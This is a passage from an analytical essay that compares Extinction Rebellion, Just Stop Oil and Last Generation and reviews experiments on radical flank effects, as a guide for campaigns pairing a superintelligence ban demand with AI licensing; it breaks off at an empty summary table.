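Even governments that attended disagreed about the aim. According to TAG24's *Fossil fuel exit talks wrap in Colombia*, a Nigerian adviser told reporters, "Not phasing out – phase down", and asked what would happen to people who lost their jobs. Tzeporah Berman, who founded the treaty initiative, said some indebted countries wanted to stop expanding but needed new projects to pay their creditors.

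The organisers avoided the need for universal consent, but this also left out the countries whose consent matters most. The nuclear ban treaty has a similar problem, although Santa Marta attracted more countries with something to give up.

The Santa Marta group's stance may have hardened its members' position at the UN. allAfrica's *COP31 Verdict* describes how negotiators in Turkey that November removed a mention of fossil fuels from an early draft after Saudi Arabia and others objected. Panama threatened to block any text that left fossil fuels out. The European Union had accepted such an omission a year earlier but now refused, citing the Santa Marta process among its reasons, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The refusal hurt countries that wanted other things from the agreement, because a proposed plan for financing adaptation to climate change lost its endorsement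 when the main text failed. Greenpeace's delegation leader welcomed the defeat of a bad deal but called leaving without any deal "still a failure for communities on the climate frontlines", according to Mail & Guardian.

### Reversals since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency and ordered officials to expand drilling. He also revoked Biden's withdrawal of large offshore areas from oil and gas leasing. In July Congress passed a law requiring at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf by 2040, which a later president can't cancel by executive order alone. The same month, New Zealand's parliament repealed its ban on new offshore exploration, which the government had blamed for discouraging investment in gas.

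Colombia had been the most important producer among the supporters of a fossil fuel treaty. President Gustavo Petro stopped granting new exploration contracts, but his term ended in August 2026. By November, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026), Colombia had left the coalition it helped found, although the other members continued with their plans.

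Banks also retreated from climate commitments. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050. HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025. Republican officials had threatened members with antitrust action. The alliance had never required banks to stop lending to fossil fuel companies, so its closure removed a weak, partial measure. Rainforest Action Network and its partners counted $869 billion in fossil fuel financing by 65 large banks in 2024, $162 billion more than in 2023, and much of that increase came before the banks began to leave.

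## Extinction Rebellion, Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Divestment campaigners mostly used conventional tactics, but from late 2018 three newer climate groups in Britain and Germany blocked roads and invited arrest. The three used similar methods, and the two British groups shared some founders, but their demands differed greatly in size. Comparing them helps show whether a smaller demand makes the public more tolerant of a disruptive group.

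| Group | Main demand | Who else supported something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion (Britain, 2018) | Net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025 | The Green Party, but with a date of 2030 |
| Just Stop Oil (Britain, 2022) | No new licences or consents for oil, gas and coal projects | The Labour Party, for licences, from 2023 |
| Last Generation (Germany, 2021) | A 100 km/h motorway limit and a permanent €9 monthly ticket for local transport | Two of the three governing parties, but with a limit of 130 km/h |

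### Extinction Rebellion and the protests of April 2019

Extinction Rebellion launched in London on 31 October 2018. It wanted the government to declare a climate emergency, reach net zero by 2025, and be guided by a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to study a question and recommend policies. Its founders cited the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded whenever at least 3.5 percent of the population took an active part. But Chenoweth had studied attempts to overthrow governments or expel occupiers, so the finding has limited bearing on climate policy in a democracy.

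On 15 April 2019 protesters occupied Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other sites in central London. They held some of them for more than a week, and police made over 1,100 arrests. Three official decisions followed quickly:

- On 1 May the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring an environment and climate emergency, without a formal vote.
- On 2 May the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, recommended a legal target of net zero by 2050.
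- On 27 June the target became law, replacing the existing commitment to cut emissions by 80 percent.

The emergency motion had no legal force, but it granted much of the group's first demand within a week of the protests. Councils had been making similar declarations since Bristol's in November 2018, and the Scottish and Welsh governments made theirs in the last days of April. Labour might eventually have proposed its motion without the protests, but they probably explain why it did so that week.

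### Advice the government had already requested

The 2050 law is much harder to credit to Extinction Rebellion, because the government began preparing it before the group existed. In April 2018 the energy minister, Claire Perry, said she would ask the committee to review Britain's target after the UN's climate scientists published their report on 1.5 °C of warming. The report came out on 8 October, and she and her Scottish and Welsh counterparts requested the advice a week later, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch.

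The committee's advice also made the target easy to accept. It estimated that net zero would cost 1 to 2 percent of national income a year by 2050, the same range Parliament had accepted in 2008 for an 80 percent cut. The committee did not consider an earlier date credible for the country as a whole. Prime Minister Theresa May, who had announced her resignation in May and wanted to leave a legacy, went ahead with the target although her finance minister warned that it could cost more than £1 trillion. In 2017, Sweden had legislated for net zero by 2045 without any such protests.

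Extinction Rebellion may still have helped the law pass quickly. In June 2019 a YouGov poll found that 27 percent of Britons named the environment among the country's top three issues, then a record. However, no one can separate the effect of the road blockades from that of other events around the same time. The BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change during the protests, the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg spoke in Parliament, and school pupils had been striking since February.

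The demand for net zero by 2025 briefly influenced the opposition. Labour's conference voted in September 2019 for net zero by 2030, far earlier than the committee thought possible. The party lost that December's election and returned to the 2050 target under its next leader.

Parliament also granted a weaker version of the third demand. Six of its committees set up Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 with 108 members. Extinction Rebellion had wanted an assembly that would work towards a 2025 target and whose decisions would bind the government. Climate Assembly UK could only advise, and the committees asked it how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, so it could not consider the group's main demand.

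### Canning Town and the turn away from disruption

In October 2019, Extinction Rebellion began another two weeks of protests in London. On the morning of the 17th, two of its members climbed onto a train at Canning Town, in a fairly poor part of east London. Angry commuters dragged one of them from the roof and kicked him, and videos of the scene spread widely.

In an internal poll, a large majority of members had opposed any action on the Underground. But anyone who accepted the group's principles could act in its name, so the leadership could not stop a small team that disagreed. The target was also hard to explain, because the protesters were delaying people who already travelled by electric train.

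The demand for net zero by 2025 did not change between April and October, which suggests that the tactics caused the hostility at Canning Town. There is little sign that the incident damaged support for climate policy. In the election two months later, every large national party promised net zero by 2050 or sooner.

The pandemic stopped mass protests in 2020, and the group never regained its earlier prominence. On the last day of 2022 it announced that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. In April 2023 it held the Big One, a legal four-day gathering in Westminster, supported by Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other organisations that had stayed away from blockades. The organisers estimated that more than 60,000 people came. The government ignored the organisers' deadline for opening talks.

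Newspapers paid more attention that month to much smaller protests by Just Stop Oil. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counts how often British newspapers mentioned each group, and notes that the Big One drew hundreds or even thousands of times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Extinction Rebellion had gained respectable allies by giving up disruption but lost much of its ability to get into the news.

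### How newspapers covered Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil launched in February 2022. Its members blocked oil terminals and motorways. In October 2022, two of them threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in the National Gallery. The following summer, members interrupted Wimbledon, a cricket match and a BBC concert.

These protests made Just Stop Oil famous despite its small size. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, Berglund and colleagues found that 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people, or 7 percent, could state its demand reasonably accurately. Most of the others who knew of it did not realise that it wanted to stop new fossil fuel production, not end all fossil fuel use immediately. The sample was not representative of the public, but the gap between awareness of the group and knowledge of its demand is very large, and the group's name probably contributed to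 it.

Newspapers became less likely to explain Just Stop Oil's demand as the group became better known. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly. In June 2023 only 2 of 34 did, although The Guardian was more sympathetic than most newspapers. In a sample from the whole press, the share of articles that quoted an activist roughly halved between those months. Reporters more often quoted politicians, members of the public and the businesses affected. Over three years, a database of press coverage classified more articles about the group under civil unrest than under any other subject, and almost as many under tennis as under climate change.

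There is also evidence that the protests drew attention to oil and gas licensing. Newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, during and slightly after a rise in articles about Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues think this was unlikely to be a coincidence, though they acknowledge that the correlation does not prove causation.

Party politics may also explain much of the increase. Labour confirmed in June 2023 that it would issue no new licences, and at the end of July Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that he would grant more than a hundred. Newspapers would have covered such a clear disagreement between the two main parties even without the protests. Coverage of licences did not rise correspondingly in the months when Just Stop Oil received the most attention, because reporters were writing about the protesters.

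### A four-part test of counterproductivity

People who call a protest counterproductive can mean several different things. Berglund and colleagues separate these meanings by asking how the protest affects public opinion and public policy, first on its demand and then on the wider movement.

| | Effect on the demand | Effect on the movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Public opinion** | Did people turn against net-zero policies? No | Did people turn against climate activism? Unclear |
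| **Public policy** | Did net-zero policy suffer? No | Did the state repress protest more? Possibly |

The group itself was very unpopular. In a YouGov survey that the researchers commissioned in 2023, 16 percent of the public, 33 percent of Labour voters and 4 percent of Conservatives viewed it favourably. Yet 82 percent of the same sample, and 74 percent of Conservatives, agreed that climate change was an important issue. Concern about climate change hardly moved between 2021 and 2025, so people could evidently dislike the protesters without changing their minds about the problem.

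Opinion on licences did change. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but the two sides were level in June and opponents led by July. By February 2025 supporters led again by about the original margin. Most of the change came from 2019 Conservative voters, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. The researchers conclude that Conservative voters were following their own party, which was arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Few voters knew Just Stop Oil's demand, so few could have turned against a ban because the group wanted one.

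This argument is persuasive, but it does not fully absolve the group. Conservative ministers used Just Stop Oil in their case for new licences. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", an insult voters could understand without knowing the group's exact demand. The accusation had some basis because the businessman Dale Vince had donated to both Labour and Just Stop Oil. A ban might have lost support that summer even without the protests, but they gave ministers an unpopular group to associate it with.

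Berglund and colleagues call Just Stop Oil "neither effective nor counterproductive", meaning that they found no lasting effect on opinion and could not tell whether any party would have taken a different position without the group. This conclusion reflects the limits of the evidence as much as the group's influence. Their first test also relies on a question about net-zero policies in general, which people were less likely to associate with Just Stop Oil than a ban on licences. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience, although their method and data are public.

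Labour leader Keir Starmer, then in opposition, and his finance spokesperson, Rachel Reeves, responded to the accusation by calling the protest group "pathetic". Labour kept its policy on licences and won the 2024 election easily. This fits Gupta's model, in which moderates who distance themselves from radicals can benefit when someone in power is willing to act, although in this case the moderates took power themselves.

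### Protest laws and prison terms

After disruptive climate protests, Parliament passed harsher laws that apply to everyone who protests in England and Wales. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 put the old offence of public nuisance into statute, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Public Order Act 2023 created offences that include locking oneself to an object or another person and interfering with major roads, railways and energy sites.

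Just Stop Oil cannot have caused the first law, because ministers introduced it in March 2021, before the group existed. They had Extinction Rebellion's blockades in mind, among other protests. Ministers first proposed many of the second law's measures in late 2021, when the group Insulate Britain was blocking motorways, but the House of Lords rejected them in January 2022. Just Stop Oil launched the next month and gave ministers a new reason to try again. According to Berglund and colleagues, police statistics show that officers used the new powers mainly against Just Stop Oil.

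The second law soon affected other campaigners. In May 2023, days after it took effect, police arrested the leader of the anti-monarchy group Republic and five colleagues on their way to a protest at the coronation of King Charles III. Officers thought the straps around their placards were for locking on. The police released all six without charge and later expressed regret.

The longest prison terms came in July 2024, when a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years and four others to four years each for conspiring to disrupt the M25 motorway. The Court of Appeal reduced the sentences in March 2025 to between two and a half and four years, still severe by British standards for nonviolent protest.

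Public attitudes to punishment depended on how pollsters described the protesters. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked about people who block a road or cause similar disruption, without naming a group. Twenty-nine percent chose prison, while 39 percent wanted a minor punishment or none. When YouGov asked in 2024 about the sentences given to Just Stop Oil members, most people approved. The questions differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the group's unpopularity made harsh sentences easier to defend.

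Berglund and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to blame protesters for their own repression. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but campaigners still have to consider the risk of repression when they choose tactics. The demand itself did not provoke these laws. Labour promised to stop new licences, and no one proposed restricting its right to campaign. A petition for the same ban would also have been legal.

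### The claim of victory

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests because the government had adopted its demand. It called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history. The order of events only weakly supports this claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | The International Energy Agency publishes a route to net zero that needs no new oil and gas fields |
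| Summer 2021 | Labour opposes development of the Cambo oil field |
| February 2022 | Just Stop Oil launches |
| January 2023 | Starmer says there should be no new North Sea fields |
| June 2023 | Labour confirms that it would issue no new licences |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the general election |
| March 2025 | Just Stop Oil claims victory |
| November 2026 | The government introduces a bill to make the ban law |

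Labour was moving towards a ban on new licences before Just Stop Oil existed, and Starmer stated this position two months before newspaper coverage of licences began to rise. Lawyers, scientists and more conventional groups such as Uplift and Greenpeace had been campaigning against new fields throughout. Just Stop Oil may have made it harder for Labour to drop the promise later, as it did with its plan to spend £28 billion a year on green investment. But a ban on licences costs the Treasury little in the short term, so Labour had less reason to abandon it anyway.

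The election was almost certainly decisive. In late 2023, Sunak's government introduced a bill requiring a licensing round every year, as Holder reported in *Government promises 'stringent' CO2 tests*. The bill lapsed when he called the election. If the Conservatives had won, they would probably have made annual licensing a legal duty, whatever the protesters had done.

The group also said in March 2025 that it had kept 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground and that courts had ruled new licences unlawful. The ban could not plausibly have had that large an effect, since companies would have had to find and extract all that oil under new licences. North Sea production in 2025 was 75 percent below its peak, according to news.at's *London will neue Öl- und Gasfelder in der Nordsee verbieten*, and the government says more licences would not reverse the decline. The courts ruled on ministers'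 approval of particular projects, not on licences in general. In January 2025, judges overturned the approvals of the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field in cases brought by Greenpeace and Uplift.

By the end of 2026 the ban was still government policy, not law. The government announced the legislation in May, as Argus Media reported in *UK to introduce Energy Independence Bill* (2026), and introduced it on 4 November. MPs approved the bill in principle on 3 December by 250 votes to 84, according to Ayes and Noes' *Energy Independence Bill be read a second time* (2026). Both houses must still approve it in detail. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons point out that a future government would find a ban in primary legislation harder to undo than a policy. A new majority could still repeal it, as New Zealand's parliament did with its own ban in 2025.

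The bill would stop the regulator from granting licences to explore new fields, but it would not stop new drilling. Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) explains that companies could obtain "Transitional Energy Certificates" to extract oil and gas next to fields that already have a licence, if they can connect the new wells to existing equipment. The law firm expects disputes, possibly in court, over where an existing field ends and a new one begins. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026) estimates that the certificates could release about 60 million barrels. The department credits the ban to Labour's manifesto.

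Fields that already have a licence matter more. Rosebank alone may contain 300 to 500 million barrels, according to NS Energy's *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences*. The energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, approved Jackdaw in October 2026 on energy security grounds, and had not decided on Rosebank when MPs voted on the bill. LBC's *Labour MPs could be forced to vote on future of Rosebank* reports that dozens of Labour MPs had written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to refuse Rosebank. Burnham promised a decision "soon", according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026).

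At its launch, Just Stop Oil asked the government to stop granting both licences and the consents that companies need to develop fields they have already licensed. The approval of Jackdaw was a defeat by that standard. In 2024 the group also adopted a much larger demand, an international agreement to stop extracting and burning fossil fuels by 2030. When it declared victory, no such agreement was in prospect, and it had obtained a partial measure that the governing party had supported for about two years.

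### Last Generation and the protection of a modest demand

Last Generation grew out of a hunger strike in Berlin before the German election of 2021. In January 2022 its members began gluing themselves to roads. They first asked for a law to stop supermarkets throwing away edible food. That autumn they asked for a speed limit and the return of the €9 ticket, which had been very popular when Germany sold it from June to August 2022.

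The group's leaders argued that small demands would expose the government's unwillingness to take even easy steps. The Federal Environment Agency estimated in 2020 that a speed limit of 100 km/h would save about 5.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year, which is less than 1 percent of Germany's emissions. The Social Democrats and Greens had both campaigned for a limit, but their coalition partner, the Free Democrats, refused one. Polls usually found a small majority for a limit of 130 km/h and much less support for the 100 km/h the group demanded.

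These demands did not make the group popular. In polls in 2022 and 2023, more than four in five Germans typically disapproved of the road blockades. Hostility increased in the autumn of 2022, when a lorry fatally injured a cyclist in Berlin and a blockade delayed a rescue vehicle. The emergency doctor at the scene judged that the delay had made no difference to her treatment, but many politicians had already blamed the protesters, whose demand for a speed limit had no bearing on that argument.

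Insulate Britain had a similar experience in 2021. It blocked motorways to demand home insulation, an uncontroversial policy that would lower heating bills, but large majorities opposed its protests. People stuck in traffic react to the disruption itself. A small demand may even make a blockade look less justified, because the disruption seems out of proportion to it.

Support for the wider German climate movement fell over the same period, from 68 percent of Germans in 2021 to 34 percent in 2023, according to the research organisation More in Common. This could be a negative radical flank effect. Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, publicly criticised Last Generation in April 2023 for turning people against each other. But Germans were also facing high energy prices and a bitter dispute over a law to replace gas boilers, either of which could have reduced support even without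 the blockades.

Concern about climate change held up better. In *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience in Germany* (2024), Brehm and Gruhl compared people who answered a long-running household survey shortly before and shortly after large protests. Concern was about 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards, and they found no group in which it clearly fell. As in Britain, the public seems to have judged the protesters separately from climate change.

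A modest demand did make it easier for officials to negotiate. In February 2023 the mayor of Hanover wrote to the parties in the federal parliament supporting some of Last Generation's demands, and the group stopped its blockades in the city. A few other mayors made similar agreements. A mayor would have found it much harder to endorse net zero by 2025. The transport minister, Volker Wissing, met the group that May but conceded nothing. The same month, Germany introduced a €49 monthly ticket, which the federal and state governments had been planning since the €9 ticket proved popular. By then Last Generation's demands were no longer small, because it was also calling for a citizens' assembly to plan an end to fossil fuel use by 2030.

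Making small demands did not protect Last Generation from the law either. Bavarian police held some members for up to 30 days to prevent further blockades, using a state law that allows detention before any offence. In May 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the protests "completely nutty", and two days later police searched 15 properties on suspicion that the group was a criminal organisation. Prosecutors in Brandenburg charged five members under the criminal organisation law in May 2024, partly over attempts to shut off oil pipelines. Berlin courts jailed several others, in a few cases for more than a year. These sentences were shorter than the longest British ones. The federal parliament passed no equivalent of the British acts because German law already gave the authorities most of the powers they wanted.

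Last Generation's activists stopped gluing themselves to roads in January 2024. The group stood in the European election that June and received about 0.3 percent of the German vote.

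## Experiments on whether radical groups and demands make moderate ones more acceptable

In a real campaign, a group's demands, its tactics and outside events affect people at the same time. Researchers can separate these effects in an experiment by randomly assigning people different descriptions of a radical group and then asking everyone about the same moderate group. Most of these experiments vary only the radicals' tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg also varied their demands, which makes their work the most relevant to a campaign that petitions for a ban.

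### Varying demands and tactics separately

Simpson and colleagues recruited 2,772 Americans online for two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. In some versions it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and in others it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Depending on the version, its members also either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

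Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, organised petitions and taught people about climate science. The table shows average support for the moderate group on a 100-point scale.

| What Climate Action Today wanted | When it was peaceful | When it damaged property |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out of some uses over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
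| End to all fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Averaged over the two demands, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2. The radical demand changed support by about half a point, well within the range of chance. The animal rights experiment gave a similar result. Support for a moderate group was no higher after people read about activists who wanted to end all use of animals for food than after they read about activists who wanted better farm conditions. Support was slightly higher when the activists had poured blood over meat delivery trucks.

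The participants' other answers fit the contrast account. After reading about stone-throwing, they rated the moderates' tactics as less radical and identified with the moderates more. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge a group mainly by its actions because any group can word its aims carefully. The researchers measured identification but did not vary it, so some people may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them.

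In the animal rights experiment, making a radical demand also lowered support for the group itself by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as using radical tactics did.

### What the result on demands leaves open

These experiments are good evidence that tactics matter more than demands, but they do not show that demands have no effect. Participants rated the violent group's tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful group's, but a one-year ban only 26 points more radical than a 15-year phase-out. A more radical demand might have had more effect.

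The comparison closest to a petition for an AI ban is between the two peaceful versions of Climate Action Today. Support for the moderates was 1.8 points higher when the peaceful group wanted a complete ban. The published averages imply a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the true effect could be as large as that of radical tactics, or slightly negative. In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand made people identify more with the moderates but did not increase support for them. The climate experiment did not reproduce the increase in identification.

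Global Warming Warning also had no policy that people could easily compare with a ban, since it mainly wanted to inform the public. The experiment therefore did not test whether a call to end fossil fuels makes a particular limit on them look reasonable. That effect is closer to what advocates mean when they say a call to ban superintelligence will help a licensing bill.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and nobody tried to link the groups. In the climate experiment, radical tactics also lowered support for the moderates once the researchers controlled for how popular participants thought the moderates were, which suggests slight guilt by association.

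### The survey around the M25 blockade

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect in a real campaign, Just Stop Oil's week of motorway protests in November 2022. For its survey, YouGov questioned a representative sample of British adults three days before the protests began, and 1,415 of them answered again in the days after the protests ended. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson also led the two experiments, so the survey is not a fully independent check on them.

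Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the survey, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The rise alone is weak evidence that the protests had an effect, because the survey had no control group and coincided with the COP27 summit. The researchers therefore also compared individuals, and found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies. Social Change Lab argues that coverage of the summit would have affected support for both, so the protests probably explain the link.

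The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the researchers could not control who heard about the protests. Someone who followed the news more closely that week could have learned more about Just Stop Oil and thought better of Friends of the Earth for reasons unrelated to the protests. The survey also asked about both groups together, which would have emphasised the contrast between them.

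The effect was small in any case. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the average rise in support.

Social Change Lab also saw signs of polarization. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil were more supportive of climate policies if they identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, but less supportive if they identified with it weakly. This pattern was clear in comparisons between people, but not in how each person changed over the two weeks, so people may have held these views before the protests.

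The survey provides almost no evidence about radical demands. Even by the following summer, few Britons could say what Just Stop Oil wanted, so they can hardly have compared its demand with that of Friends of the Earth.

### Tests in other countries

Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the benefit to moderates. The largest, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French adults reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The researchers found no evidence that a more moderate group benefited.

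*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three invented news reports about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. Average support for their actions was 8.0 out of 11 when they stood in the park and 5.9 when they blocked the street. The attack did not increase sympathy for them. Support for their demands was about the same in all three versions, as were feelings towards Fridays for Future, the moderate group in the study, and willingness to vote for each of the main parties.

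These participants volunteered through social media and a mailing list, and they were more often male and left-wing than Germans in general. Many had probably already made up their minds about climate protesters. Nearly a quarter of those who read about the protest in the park remembered the activists blocking a street. One short article may have had little effect on people who had seen months of news about Last Generation.

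Researchers also disagree about whether disruptive tactics damage the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three earlier American experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which such tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, found that blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but found no evidence of harm to the wider movement. Simpson and colleagues and Joly and colleagues found no such harm either. Sample size may account for part of the disagreement, since an experiment with 8,001 people can detect a loss too small to detect among a few hundred.

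### Violent groups

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested whether moderates gain support when other activists use violence. In its British experiment, 485 people read about students protesting against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. Support for a peaceful group was 3.4 out of 7 when a second group was also peaceful, and 4.1 when the second group harassed people and injured a security guard. The difference is half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind.

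In the researchers' American experiment, which was about a campaign against fracking, the moderates' gain was much smaller and could have been due to chance. But the violent group lost support when people read about it alongside a peaceful one.

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment and found virtually no effect on the moderates (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Kane published the study without peer review and tested only 127 people, all living in the United States. A sample this small could easily have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have shown an effect as large as the original.

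Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable to nonviolent radicals. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found many positive effects on moderates and concluded that negative effects were more likely when radicals used violence. Studies that found no effect were rare in the review, perhaps partly because researchers and journals are less inclined to publish them.

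The warning about violence seems to conflict with the experiments, in which moderates sometimes gained from activists who threw stones or injured people, but the studies measured different things. Participants in the experiments rated their support for a peaceful group minutes after reading about a violent one. Outside the experiments, months of hostile news coverage may come between the violence and an election. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that Green parties received fewer votes near the sites of environmental sabotage, and that violent protests in the 1960s moved white Americans towards the Republicans. A voter could think better of peaceful campaigners by comparison and still vote for a party that promises order.

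### Moderates who keep their distance

How moderates respond to radicals may explain some of the conflicting results. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, reported in the preprint *They’re going too far*, a moderate climate group gained support from the presence of radicals only when it actively distanced itself from their actions, and not when it endorsed them. Participants saw the group that distanced itself as less radical and identified with it more.

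Moderates would find it harder to distance themselves from a demand than from an act of vandalism. A moderate group can condemn vandalism and still share the vandals' aim. To reject a demand for a ban, it has to say that the ban would be wrong or unnecessary, which some of its own members may not believe. Saying so could also give opponents an argument against the weaker measures the group wants. The Austrian experiment did not test this situation, because its radicals differed from the moderates in their tactics.

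### Tests of the Overton window

Researchers can more easily test whether an extreme proposal makes a milder one look moderate than whether it shifts the whole range of acceptable policies. In survey experiments reported in *Centrist by Comparison* (Simonovits, 2017), participants who saw an additional, more extreme option judged the milder option on the same side of the debate to be closer to the political centre. This supports the idea that contrast can make positions, as well as tactics, look more moderate, and it partly offsets the weak effect of demands in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

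But a person may agree that a proposal is moderate and still oppose it. A legislator who sees licensing as the middle option between a ban on superintelligence and no rules may still prefer no rules. Simonovits's main finding is about how people perceive a position, and a change in perception is only the first of several steps towards a change in policy.

Psychologists have also studied large demands as opening bids. In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975), Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for at least two years. Nearly everyone refused. When the same person then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, half agreed, compared with about one in six of those who heard only the smaller request.

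A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to social movements. When one person made the large request and a different person made the small one, only about one in ten students agreed, fewer than when they heard the small request alone. Cialdini and his colleagues explained that when the same person makes both requests, people see the smaller one as a concession and feel they should concede something in return. They don't feel this obligation towards a second person who has conceded nothing.

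If politics works similarly, a group that demands a ban and then settles for licensing might benefit from its larger first demand, but a separate group that only ever asked for licensing would not. The comparison is speculative, since each version of the experiment involved at most a few dozen students and the requests were for small favours. Still, it suggests that an opening bid and a radical flank work differently, although advocates often treat them as the same.

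### How fringe opinions become acceptable to express

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied what makes people willing to reveal an unpopular opinion. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they offered people in eight strongly Republican states a small payment to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Some participants believed their choice was anonymous, while others expected that a researcher might contact them about it.

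In private, 54 percent accepted the offer, but only 34 percent did so when someone might find out. The gap almost disappeared among people who had been told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, and after the election it disappeared among the others too. Private acceptance did not rise, so the news seems to have made people more open about a view they already held.

This experiment tested behaviour, not just stated opinion, although the behaviour cost the participants nothing. People became more willing to express a position once they believed it was popular, which supports part of what Joseph Overton described. The result gives less support to the later advice to make extreme demands, because people changed their behaviour in response to information about how many others agreed with them. An extreme demand with few visible supporters would not show people that many others agreed,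 and might convince private sympathisers that they were alone.

The American freeze campaign avoided this problem because local votes made its existing majority visible.

### Missing evidence about officials

The strategic case for maximal demands is mainly that they make officials more willing to accept partial measures, but most of the experiments measure how the public reacts to protest groups with different tactics. Schifeling and Hoffman did study a radical demand in their work on divestment, but they measured newspaper coverage, and Haines measured donations.

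Public opinion influences officials, so these findings are relevant to them. But a four-point gain on a 100-point scale, measured minutes after participants read a description, may fade long before anyone votes on a bill. Officials also know more than the participants did. They deal with moderate groups directly and can tell licensing from a ban without a radical group for comparison. They also have to consider costs, donors and party leaders.

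*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) reports an experiment in which Belgian national and regional politicians watched different versions of a television news report about a demonstration. The politicians gave the issue more importance, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act when the crowd was larger and when the protesters agreed with each other. These two features had the most influence.

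The finding about unity is a reason for caution about radical flanks. If politicians give less weight to a movement whose members disagree, a public argument between people who want a ban and people who want limits could reduce both groups' influence, even if it made the moderates look reasonable. But Wouters and Walgrave varied agreement within one demonstration. Politicians may react differently to two separate organisations with different demands, particularly if both agree that the problem is serious.

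In a closer test, some legislators or their staff would read about a peaceful campaign for a ban and others about a campaign for licensing alone, and all of them would then judge the same licensing bill. Researchers would also need to find out whether participants would vote for the bill or only thought it moderate, and to ask them again some weeks later.

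## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Seven campaigns are too few to establish a rule, and they differed in many ways besides their demands. The table shows the number of years from the start of each campaign to the measure named, and the last column rates the evidence that the campaign caused that measure.

| Case | Demand | Tactics | Who could grant it | Partial measure obtained | Years taken | Effect on moderates | Main cost | Causal evidence |
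|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
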